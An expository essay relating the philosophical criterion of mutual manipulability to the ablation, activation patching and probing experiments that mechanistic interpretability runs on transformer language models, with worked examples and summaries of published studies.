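# Activation Patching and Ablation as Tests of Whether a Component Belongs to a Neural Network's Mechanism

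## The criterion and the parts of a network it is applied to

Ablation and activation patching are experiments used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained neural networks do by finding the computations inside them. To ablate a part of a network, a researcher replaces its output with a value meant to remove its contribution, then measures how the network's behaviour changes. To patch a part, the researcher copies its internal values from a run on one input into a run on a different input. Researchers usually use these techniques to support a claim that a certain component is a working part of the mechanism behind a certain behaviour.

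Biologists have made claims of that kind about neurons, muscles and ion channels for much longer, and philosophers of science have asked what evidence would justify them. Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* gives the best-known answer. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and engaging the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Craver calls this mutual manipulability. An ablation clearly helps test the first condition. It is much less clear whether experiments on networks also test the second, and whether meeting both conditions would be enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism.

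### Working parts and earlier causes

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when tapped on the head. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) use this reflex as their main example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* because neuroscientists can trace it from start to finish. Touch receptors turn the tap into an electrical signal, which two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, pass through intervening networks to the motor neurons and muscles. Chemical messengers such as glutamate carry the signal between cells. All of these belong to the mechanism for backing up, but many other things inside the worm do not. Constitutive relevance is the relation that only a mechanism's working parts have to the phenomenon the mechanism produces.

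Relevance is always relative to a phenomenon. On this view, mechanisms are for particular things the worm does, not for the worm or its nervous system as a whole. Likewise, a claim that a component of a language model "is in the circuit" would mean nothing until someone says which behaviour the circuit is for.

Explaining by parts also differs from explaining by earlier causes, a distinction the philosopher Wesley Salmon drew in 1984. An etiological explanation of the worm's reversal cites the worm's evolution and development, while a constitutive explanation describes the pieces whose joint activity makes up the reversal. For a network, the training data and procedure are earlier causes of an answer, and the components at work while the network computes the answer are candidates for parts.

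The distinction matters because a cause has to be separate from its effect. Craver and colleagues borrow an example from David Lewis: speaking a whole sentence does not cause you to speak its first half. Likewise, a neuron's electrical spike includes its own rising phase, so neither can cause the other. By the same reasoning, the firing of ALML does not cause the worm's whole process of reversing when touched, because it is part of that process, but it does cause the backward movement at the end.

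### Mutual manipulability

Write S for the whole system and ψ for what it does (the worm, reversing when touched), X for a part and φ for what the part does (the neuron, firing). Craver's 2007 account has three conditions:

- **Parthood.** X is a part of S.
- **CR1, bottom-up.** If an ideal intervention sets φ to some value φ₁, then ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- **CR2, top-down.** If an ideal intervention sets ψ to some value ψ₁, then φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

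The functions f and g mean only that one thing depends on the other in some regular way. Craver took the conditions from laboratory practice. Neuroscientists destroy or silence a neuron and check whether the animal behaves as before. They also stimulate the neuron with an electrode and check whether the behaviour appears. Both are bottom-up experiments and fall under CR1. For CR2, they record from the neuron while triggering the behaviour by tapping the worm's head.

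What follows when only some of these experiments succeed? Let B stand for "manipulating φ changes ψ", T for "manipulating ψ changes φ", and R for "X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing". For something that is already a part of the system, Craver's wording gives two rules:

- (B and T) → R
- (not-B and not-T) → not-R

A component is relevant if an experimenter gets both results and irrelevant if the experimenter gets neither. Getting only one result leaves the question undecided.

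Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, instead take mutual manipulability to be both necessary and sufficient, as they did in a 2017 paper. Craver and colleagues replied to the earlier paper that this reading misplaces a negation. That reading needs the rule "not-(B and T) → not-R", which excludes a part if either manipulation fails, whereas Craver wrote that both must fail. Craver also stated the positive rule with "if" throughout and offered counterexamples to the claim that mutual manipulability is necessary.

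Baumgartner and Casini have two good replies. First, the contrapositive of the second rule is R → (B or T), so even on Craver's own wording at least one of the two results is necessary. Second, Craver did not always keep to that wording. Blood flow in the brain increases while a person performs a cognitive task, but preventing the increase does not prevent the performance, and Craver concluded in 2007 that blood flow is not a component of the mechanism. That is a case of T without B, which the official rule leaves undecided. So Craver and colleagues seem right about the rule as written, and Baumgartner and Casini seem right that Craver sometimes used a stronger one. The difference matters for networks because, under the rule as written, an ablation that changes nothing does not exclude a component whose activity responds when the behaviour occurs.

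### Matched interlevel experiments

A deeper objection concerned CR2 itself. Craver had taken the notion of an ideal intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, where an intervention on one variable with respect to another may affect the second only through the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way with respect to its own part. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that moves when touched because certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure. The movement cannot change without some change in the cells that make it up, and it does not cause what those cells do. A touch must therefore affect the cells by a route that does not run through the movement, which makes it a common cause of both, and the definition forbids this. If so, no experiment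 could satisfy CR2. Craver and colleagues concede the point about wholes and parts and redescribe the experiment. They treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input condition, ψ_in, to an output condition, ψ_out. The tap on the head is then an intervention on ψ_in, an event that comes before the neuron fires and does not contain the firing, and the tap causes the firing in the ordinary way.

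Others had moved in this direction. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had argued that an important class of relations between mechanisms and their parts is causal. Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, observed that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, and inferred that an argument for their impossibility must contain a mistake. On this account, scientists intervene on the input to the whole. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, keeps the relevance relation non-causal but treats the manipulations as causal relations between a component and temporal parts of the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini object to intervening on the input, since a changed input is arguably not a changed phenomenon.

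The revised criterion goes by the name of matched interlevel experiments. It drops parthood as a separate condition and splits CR1 in two. An experimenter establishes that X and its φ-ing are constitutively relevant to a mechanism that ψs by showing all of the following:

- **CR1i (inhibition).** The experimenter brings about ψ_in while a bottom-up intervention prevents or inhibits X's φ-ing, and detects that ψ_out changes or fails to occur.
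- **CR1e (excitation).** The experimenter stimulates X's φ-ing by a bottom-up intervention, and detects ψ_out.
- **CR2\* (top-down).** The experimenter brings about ψ_in, detects ψ_out, and also detects X's φ-ing.
- **Matching.** The φ-ing that the experimenter activates or inhibits in CR1i and CR1e is of the same kind as the φ-ing detected in CR2\*, and the two occur within overlapping quantitative ranges.

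The three experiments are easy to picture if every variable is either on or off. When the input is on and the component is off, the output should be off. When the component is switched on by hand, the output should be on. When the input and output are both on, the component should turn out to be on.

The matching condition is needed because "activity" can refer to different things. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then "activates" the same neuron with a steady train of spikes at 80 Hz and sees the worm turn. The steady train is a different activity, so the experiment does not show what the bursts do. Activities can also differ in amount. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and driving ALML hard enough poisons and kills it, but brushing the worm cannot kill the neuron. Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague,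 and they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how much their values must overlap.

According to Craver and colleagues, these four conditions detect causal betweenness. X's φ-ing lies causally between the input ψ_in and the output ψ_out when the input contributes to producing the φ-ing and the φ-ing contributes to producing the output. The experiments are evidence for this relation, which is what makes a claim of constitutive relevance true. Causal betweenness resembles mediation in statistics, where one variable affects another partly or wholly through a third.

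Baumgartner and Casini think it is ambiguous to say that a component lies "between" input and output. If this means only that a causal path leads from input to output through the component, then CR2\* plus either one of the bottom-up experiments would establish it, and Matching would add nothing. If it means that some actual effect travels the whole path, Matching has an obvious purpose. Their example is the drug finasteride, which lowers testosterone. Testosterone below a certain threshold causes hair growth, but if the drug cannot lower it that far, both causal links exist and the drug still never affects hair growth through them. The second reading is stronger and worth keeping, though Baumgartner and Casini also construct a two-path system that satisfies all four conditions while no effect ever travels through the component.

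Craver and colleagues claim only that the conditions are sufficient. A person has two kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood. If one is removed, the other compensates, so CR1i fails for an organ that is obviously part of the mechanism. A bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the spindle between the pedals, fails in another way. The bicycle will not go without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling does not change it. Baumgartner and Casini reply that if pedalling cannot affect the bracket, the bracket is not causally between the pedalling and the motion. They also object that the revision no longer separates parts from non-parts, because it has no rule for irrelevance.

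### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and these experiments intervene on the parts of a transformer. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers.

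That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total. Each layer of the network computes something from the current total and adds the result back in, so that the stream at the last layer is the sum of the initial vector and everything the layers have contributed. Two kinds of component do the adding:

- An attention head moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mixture of (transformed) vectors from those positions, and adds the mixture to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all.
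- An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix before adding the outcome to the stream. The intermediate numbers belong to the layer's neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small.

An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input. For a neuron this is a single number, and for the output of a head it is a vector. Weights, in contrast, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. At the end, the model compares the final stream at the last position with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one complete computation from tokens to logits.

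As an example with invented figures, suppose the prompt has a plural subject, "The keys", and the model's logits are 14 for "are" and 11 for "is". The logit difference is 3, which makes "are" about e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as "is". Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split that difference into one contribution per component if they hold fixed a rescaling step that the model applies before computing logits. Suppose one attention head contributes 2 of the 3. Subtracting its contribution at the end leaves a difference of 1, which makes "are" only about 2.7 times as probable as "is". But if researchers remove the head's output where it enters the stream, every later component receives a different input, and the difference may fall by more or less than 2.

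Experimenters have far better access to a neural network than a neuroscientist has to a worm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) observes that measurements on a network are exact, experiments are perfectly repeatable, and researchers can intervene at any point with arbitrary precision. But this access doesn't determine what the network's parts are, whereas neuroscientists can rely on anatomy to identify neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network's obvious structural units often don't correspond to meaningful roles, and that researchers increasingly look for units spread over many neurons, such as directions in activation space. "Component" therefore has to cover any unit on which someone intervenes.

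A network's weights are the counterpart of the bicycle bracket. They make every behaviour possible, but no prompt changes them during a forward pass, so a top-down experiment can never detect a change in them. The revised criterion can therefore establish the relevance of activations, and of components insofar as they have those activations, but not of weights.

### The criterion translated

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a network as a causal graph from inputs to outputs, in which each neuron or attention head is a mediator. Causal betweenness requires this structure, so it can be translated into terms that apply to networks. The table does this for subject–verb agreement. Its third column lists proposals, and its fourth lists the doubts that evidence would have to remove.

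| Part of the criterion | In the worm | Proposed stand-in in a network | What remains to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ_in | A tap on the head | A prompt that calls for the behaviour, such as one with a plural subject | Whether changing the prompt engages this behaviour and little else |
| ψ_out | Backward movement | A higher logit for "are" than for "is" | Whether this one score captures the behaviour |
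| X and its φ-ing | ALML and its firing | A head, neuron, MLP layer or direction, and its activation | Whether the unit is a sensible one |
| CR1i | Disable ALML, tap the head, see no reversal | Ablate the component on the prompt and see the logit difference shrink | Whether the replacement value removes the contribution and does nothing else |
| CR1e | Drive ALML with current and see a reversal | Patch in the activation from a plural prompt during a run on a singular one, and see "are" gain on "is" | Whether a run on a contrasting prompt can stand in for an unstimulated worm |
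| CR2\* | Tap the head and record from ALML as the worm reverses | Vary the prompt and record the activation in runs where the model answers correctly | Whether researchers make this measurement or take it for granted |
| Matching | The current produces the kind and rate of firing that a tap produces | The imposed activation resembles those that ordinary prompts produce | Whether ablated and patched values meet this standard |
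| Causal betweenness | The tap acts on the movement through ALML | The prompt acts on the logits through the component | Whether any effect travels the whole route |

Researchers already have names for the two bottom-up rows. Necessity corresponds to CR1i and sufficiency to CR1e. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of this kind of agreement, intervenes on the activations of one or more components and calculates their necessity and sufficiency for the behaviour. It counts a model as passing on a pair of prompts only if the model gives "is" the higher probability after the singular subject and "are" the higher probability after the plural one.

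A few philosophers and researchers have applied the literature on mechanisms to neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should investigate complex AI systems as biologists investigate organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into sub-functions, assigning these to parts, and rebuilding the system to check the result. Their main example is a group of curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections that feed these neurons, tested the neurons on natural and synthetic images, and then built an artificial copy by setting its weights by hand. The copy responded to the same images in much the same way. Kästner and Crook focus on strategies of discovery and do not apply mutual manipulability as a test. Much of the evidence in their example comes from showing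 the network images and recording neurons, which is closer to CR2\* than to CR1.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for causal-mechanistic explanations, which trace step by step how organised components produce a phenomenon. They also adopt three requirements from Harding (2023) that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property of the input. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a simple classifier trained on them can recover it. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. Third, it must be possible to make the model misrepresent an input, so patching in activations from an input that has the property should make the model more likely to treat another input as having it. These requirements closely resemble CR2\*, CR1i and CR1e, though they address what an activation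 represents, and none of them corresponds to Matching. The information requirement is also weaker than CR2\*, because a correlation satisfies it, whereas in CR2\* the experimenter brings about the input condition and observes its effect on the component.

Philosophers who describe how interpretability researchers work tend to leave out the top-down half of the criterion. Williams and colleagues write that researchers often infer a component's role by ablating, patching or steering it (pushing its activation in a chosen direction) and watching the effect on behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes interventions as piecemeal changes to the parts of a supposed mechanism, made to learn what each part contributes. Both describe CR1, and ablation is the simplest experiment of that type.

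## Removing a component: ablation as the bottom-up half

To ablate a component, a researcher chooses a behaviour, a number that measures it, and a value to put in place of the component's output. Take subject–verb agreement again, with the logit difference between "are" and "is" as the measure. The researcher first runs the model on "The keys" without touching anything and gets a difference of 3. In a second run on the same prompt, the model computes as usual up to the chosen attention head. The researcher then overwrites the head's output and lets the remaining layers carry on from the altered residual stream. Suppose the difference is now 1.2. The head's effect on this prompt is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, or 60% of the original difference. The researcher would normally repeat this on many prompts and average the results. For a component c, a replacement value v, a prompt x and a measure M:

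effect of c = M(x) − M(x, with c set to v)

The choice of measure can determine whether a researcher finds an effect. In this example, the model still prefers "are" after the ablation, so a researcher who counted only correct answers would find no effect.

The replacement value also matters. Zero ablation sets the component's output to a vector of zeros, so the component contributes nothing. Mean ablation sets the output to its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation sets it to the component's output on another prompt, so the component contributes information about a different input. Because these methods test different things, *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, recommends stating the type of ablation as part of the claim.

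Early neural-network researchers ablated units at random and found that performance declined gradually instead of collapsing, as Millière and Buckner describe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Researchers now more often ablate a component because they suspect it has a particular role, much as neurologists study patients with damage to one area of the brain.

### What a drop in performance shows

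Overwriting the head on a prompt that calls for the behaviour is the inhibition experiment of CR1i, so a smaller logit difference is evidence that the head is necessary. This sense of necessity is fairly weak, because it means only that the behaviour depends on the component in this model and on these prompts. The component might not do anything specific to the behaviour.

The bicycle's bottom bracket passes the same test, although it only holds the spindle in place. Craver and colleagues call such things standing conditions, and say that every mechanism they know of relies on some. They still count the bracket as part of the drive train, and point out that it has to stay the same for the moving parts to work.

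Some activations in language models behave like standing conditions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. LLaMA2-7B has at most four, located at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141 across inputs, while a typical activation is around 0.2. When Sun and colleagues set the four to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and it could no longer predict ordinary text. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. But setting the four to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being present, but their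 small variation between inputs makes almost no difference.

Zero ablation would thus make the massive activations look equally necessary for agreement and for nearly everything else the model does, while mean ablation would make them look irrelevant. Both results are correct because the two ablations remove different things.

### Parts that every task uses

A component can also be necessary for everything while responding to the input, and the first MLP layer is a good candidate. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest set of a model's weights that can make bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the token embeddings were enough to closely reproduce the pattern of bigram predictions (a correlation of 0.959). The first MLP layer holds the largest share of these weights.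 They also found that the first layer as a whole sharply shifts the residual stream from representing the current token towards predicting the next one. Later layers build on that shift. Ablating the bigram weights left models repeating a single frequent token, while ablating a random set of the same size, spread over the network in the same way, had almost no effect.

By the standard of causal betweenness, the first MLP layer seems to be a genuine part of the mechanism for agreement, because its output depends on whether the prompt contains "key" or "keys", and the choice of verb depends on that output. *The Neuroscience Lens* reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar case, an early position in the residual stream that every computation passes through. It compares the position to a factory's power line, which every manufacturing process depends on but which is not part of any of them.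 The comparison seems to fit massive activations better than the first MLP layer, since electricity is the same whatever the factory makes, while the layer's output changes with the prompt.

Craver's account allows a part to serve more than one phenomenon. The worm's muscles belong to the mechanism for backing up even though the worm also uses them to crawl forward. But someone who presents a "circuit for agreement" usually wants to explain how the model handles agreement in particular, and a list of parts that would serve equally well for addition doesn't explain that. Specificity is therefore a further requirement, which neither mutual manipulability nor its revision includes.

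### Double dissociation

The usual control in ablation studies is to remove a random set of components of the same size. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), for example, compares an intact model, a randomly ablated one and one with a chosen set of parameters removed, to separate the effect of losing those parameters from the effect of losing any parameters. This control is worth using, but it can't show that a component is specific to one behavior, because the bigram weights pass it easily even though the model needs them for everything.

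Neuropsychologists have a better control called double dissociation, which *The Neuroscience Lens* credits to Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. In a double dissociation, damage to area A impairs ability X but not Y, and damage to area B impairs Y but not X. To look for one in a network, researchers ablate each circuit and test the model on both tasks. The invented figures below show the percentage points of accuracy lost in two possible models.

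| Circuit ablated | Model with separate parts: agreement / addition | Model with shared parts: agreement / addition |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement circuit | 60 / 5 | 60 / 58 |
| Addition circuit | 4 / 55 | 57 / 62 |

A researcher who ablated only the agreement circuit and tested only agreement would see a 60-point loss in both models and could not tell them apart. Testing addition as well would help, but if addition survived, agreement might be the more fragile task. Ablating the addition circuit rules out that explanation, because in the first model it damages addition but not agreement.

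### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this kind of comparison on a large scale. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence), a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a school science exam.

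They found the circuits automatically. For each of 1,000 training examples per task, they paired the original prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer. They estimated each unit's contribution to the difference by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by a gradient, the rate at which the score for the correct answer changes with that activation. This approximates the result of swapping the activations one at a time, which would take far more runs. One method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important unit. The other, RelP (relevance patching), computes the gradient with modified rules meant to track the real effect of a swap more closely.

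For each example, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its examples. They did all this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units ("component-level" circuits) and once with individual MLP neurons. Then they set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples per task. They calculated necessity against a random set of units of the same number and type:

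necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 100%, falls to 80% without the random set and to 30% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. To measure specificity, they took the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated and subtracted the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. In the invented table above, this gap for agreement is 56 points in the first model and 3 in the second. The actual results were:

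| Units and method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The component-level circuits were consistent across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron-level circuits were much more specific to their task, but only a few of the neurons that matter for one addition problem matter for most others. Mean ablation gave similar results. The gaps between the damage from ablating a task's own circuit and from ablating another task's were 1.6 and 6.9 points for the component-level circuits, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for the neuron-level ones.

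Circuits lack specificity at the component level because they overlap. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined units, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers and the other three were attention heads. One of these heads sent most of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, a pattern that Sun and colleagues link to massive activations.

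Li and Subramani also compared tasks in pairs, ablating the components shared by both circuits separately from those found in only one. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The size of these circuits explains part of the result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers in total, so a circuit made of the top 10% has 24 units. EAP-IG's circuits for single addition problems contain, on average, nearly 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers, and deleting that many would ruin performance on any task. RelP picks a smaller share of MLP layers in the two Gemma models, and the gap there rises to about 13 points. But the gap stays within about a point of zero in the other three models, so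 the circuits' size and make-up don't explain everything. The study is strong evidence that a high necessity score doesn't establish specificity. It is weaker evidence about small circuits that researchers have worked out by hand, and it doesn't cover larger models or tasks with several steps.

Other work also finds that the effects of ablation vary in specificity. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated finer units, which were features spread over many neurons. Ablating the features for facts about countries left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100% in most cases, while ablating those for transforming verbs lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62–73%. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like a patient with Broca's aphasia (halting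 speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). The two sets shared many heads, although neurologists have long treated the aphasias as separate disorders.

Even a clean dissociation can mislead researchers about what a component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip that ran the Commodore 64 and removed its transistors one at a time, checking whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors carry out simple operations like adding that aren't specific to any game, and one game may happen to need an operation that the other two don't. Specificity is relative to the tasks compared, so a circuit that looks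 specific to addition when compared with science questions may also serve subtraction.

### When an ablation changes nothing

A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one because a backup component can hide what the ablated one contributes. If two heads each supply enough evidence for "are" and a later layer needs only one of them, ablating either head alone will change nothing, but ablating both will break the behaviour. A null result therefore shows only that the model can produce the behaviour without this component while everything else is intact.

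Sometimes the model could barely do the task before ablation. On Boolean logic, Gemma 2 2B was right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so Li and Subramani could not expect an ablation to lower its accuracy much.

Averaging over examples can also hide an effect. In another experiment on the same model, Li and Subramani ablated features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For indirect object identification, accuracy stayed at 100% when they ablated the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples. But when they ablated each example's own top features, the correct name became at least 100,000 times less probable. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that identify the name differ between sentences.

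## Varying the input and recording the component: the top-down half

To find out whether a component responds when the behaviour occurs, which an ablation does not show, a researcher builds two inputs that differ as little as possible, only one of which calls for the behaviour. The researcher runs the model on both without interfering and compares what the component does. In the worm, the equivalent experiment is to record from the neuron ALML with and without a tap on the head. Craver and colleagues treat the recording without the tap as the control condition.

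For the tendency to choose "are" over "is", the two inputs could be "The keys" and "The key". If a is the activation of component c at a chosen token, x₁ the prompt that engages the behaviour and x₀ its partner, then:

response of c = a(x₁) − a(x₀)

If a neuron has the value 2.1 on "The keys" and 0.3 on "The key", its response is the difference, 1.8. For an attention head, the response is a vector. Researchers normally average the response over many nouns, because any single pair of words also differs in ways unrelated to grammatical number.

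### The contrast decides what the experiment is about

Neuroscientists use the same design to find the brain's language areas. They compare activity while people read English sentences with activity while they read strings of non-words such as "zood". According to *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), this contrast reliably picks out areas that process language but do not serve other functions. The same contrast would be a poor way to study agreement, because sentences and non-words differ in meaning, grammar and vocabulary. The table gives some alternatives.

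| Pair of inputs | What differs | What a responding component may track |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys" / "The key" | The number of the subject | Plural subjects, or the need for a plural verb |
| "The keys" / "The doors" | The noun | The meaning of the word |
| "The keys are" / "The keys is" | Whether the verb agrees | Errors in text that is already there |
| "The keys" / "The zood" | Whether the noun is a word | Familiar vocabulary |

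The choice of contrast therefore determines which phenomenon is studied. The comparison doesn't reveal what the two inputs have in common. Suppose an attention head finds the subject of a sentence and copies its grammatical number to the position where the verb will go. The head attends to "keys" in one run and "key" in the other with the same attention weights, but it copies a different vector. A researcher who recorded only the attention pattern would see no difference between the runs.

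*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses a contrast like the third one. It compares the activations at the last token of grammatical sentences with those of matching ungrammatical ones. For each unit it takes absolute values and computes Welch's t, the difference between the two means divided by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₀) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here m is the mean, s² the variance and n the number of sentences in each condition. The top 1% of units by this score count as the units for that kind of agreement. Taking absolute values gives a score near zero to a unit that goes from +2 to −2, even though that unit responds strongly. Because the sentences already contain the verb, this step measures how the model reacts to agreement in a text, which may differ from how it chooses a verb itself.

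### Interventions on the input and correlations in a dataset

Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from the activations it produces. A probe is often just a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off. If a probe can tell singular from plural subjects in sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the subject's number.

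Whether such a result is causal depends on where the inputs came from, and much less on whether the researcher compared averages, looked at attention patterns or trained a probe. In ordinary text, plural subjects often appear with words like "many" and "these". A neuron that responds only to "many" would therefore help a probe predict number, even though changing "key" to "keys" would not affect it. If the researcher instead writes pairs of inputs that differ only in the number of the noun, any difference in activation is an effect of that change.

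Correlations between inputs and activations are easier to interpret in neural networks than in brains. Without deliberately added randomness, the activations in a forward pass depend only on the prompt and the fixed weights. If an activation correlates with plural subjects, some property of the prompt must be responsible, and the only uncertainty is which one.

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) removes that doubt by editing real sentences. It changes a noun's number or grammatical gender and estimates the average effect on the vector that represents it. The paper argues that real sentences give an unbiased estimate, unlike sentences built from templates.

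Some writers call this whole family of methods correlational. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the word even to probing methods that don't use a trained classifier. Craver and colleagues think the label is only partly accurate for top-down experiments. These experiments vary the input and record how the component responds, so they show that the input causally affects the component, but their evidence linking the component to the output is still correlational.

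### Why the model must also produce the behaviour

CR2\* requires the experimenter to detect the output as well as the component's activity. Otherwise the experiment would show only that the prompt affects the component, perhaps in runs where the mechanism failed. If a tap makes ALML fire but the worm doesn't back up, the recording doesn't show the mechanism for backing up at work.

Language models often give a wrong answer even when their activations contain information about the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials where a model chose the wrong one of roughly 50 candidate answers. A probe on the final layer's residual stream still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. A researcher who pooled all trials would count activations from these failures as evidence about how the model gets answers right. Recording only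 on pairs where the model answers both prompts correctly avoids this error.

### Sterile effects

A component can meet all of CR2\* and still do nothing. In his 2007 book, Craver calls such components sterile effects. His example is the rise in blood flow during a mental task.

A two-neuron network shows how this happens. Suppose neurons n and m are both +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3m + 0n. The correct verb always gets the higher logit. Both neurons change sign whenever the subject changes number, and a probe can read number perfectly from either. But setting n to zero has no effect on the logit difference, while setting m to zero removes the network's preference between the verbs.

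Baumgartner and Casini make the same point with causal diagrams. A positive result on CR2\* fits a chain from input to component to output, but it fits equally well if the input affects the component and the output separately, as it does with n. Recording the component more precisely would not distinguish these two structures, so the researcher has to intervene on it.

### Decodable information that makes no difference

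Early work on probing often took a successful probe as a sign that the model relied on the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from one such model and 82.9% from a comparison model trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Guessing would give 50%.

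Much of that information came from the pre-trained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task with strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter inserted at random. These results show that models store properties their task doesn't require. They do not directly show that a model ignores such a property, because the researchers did not remove it from a trained model.

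In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property from the activations of BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the direction it used. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, an activation h becomes h − (w·h)w. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words and compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

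| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest class) | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

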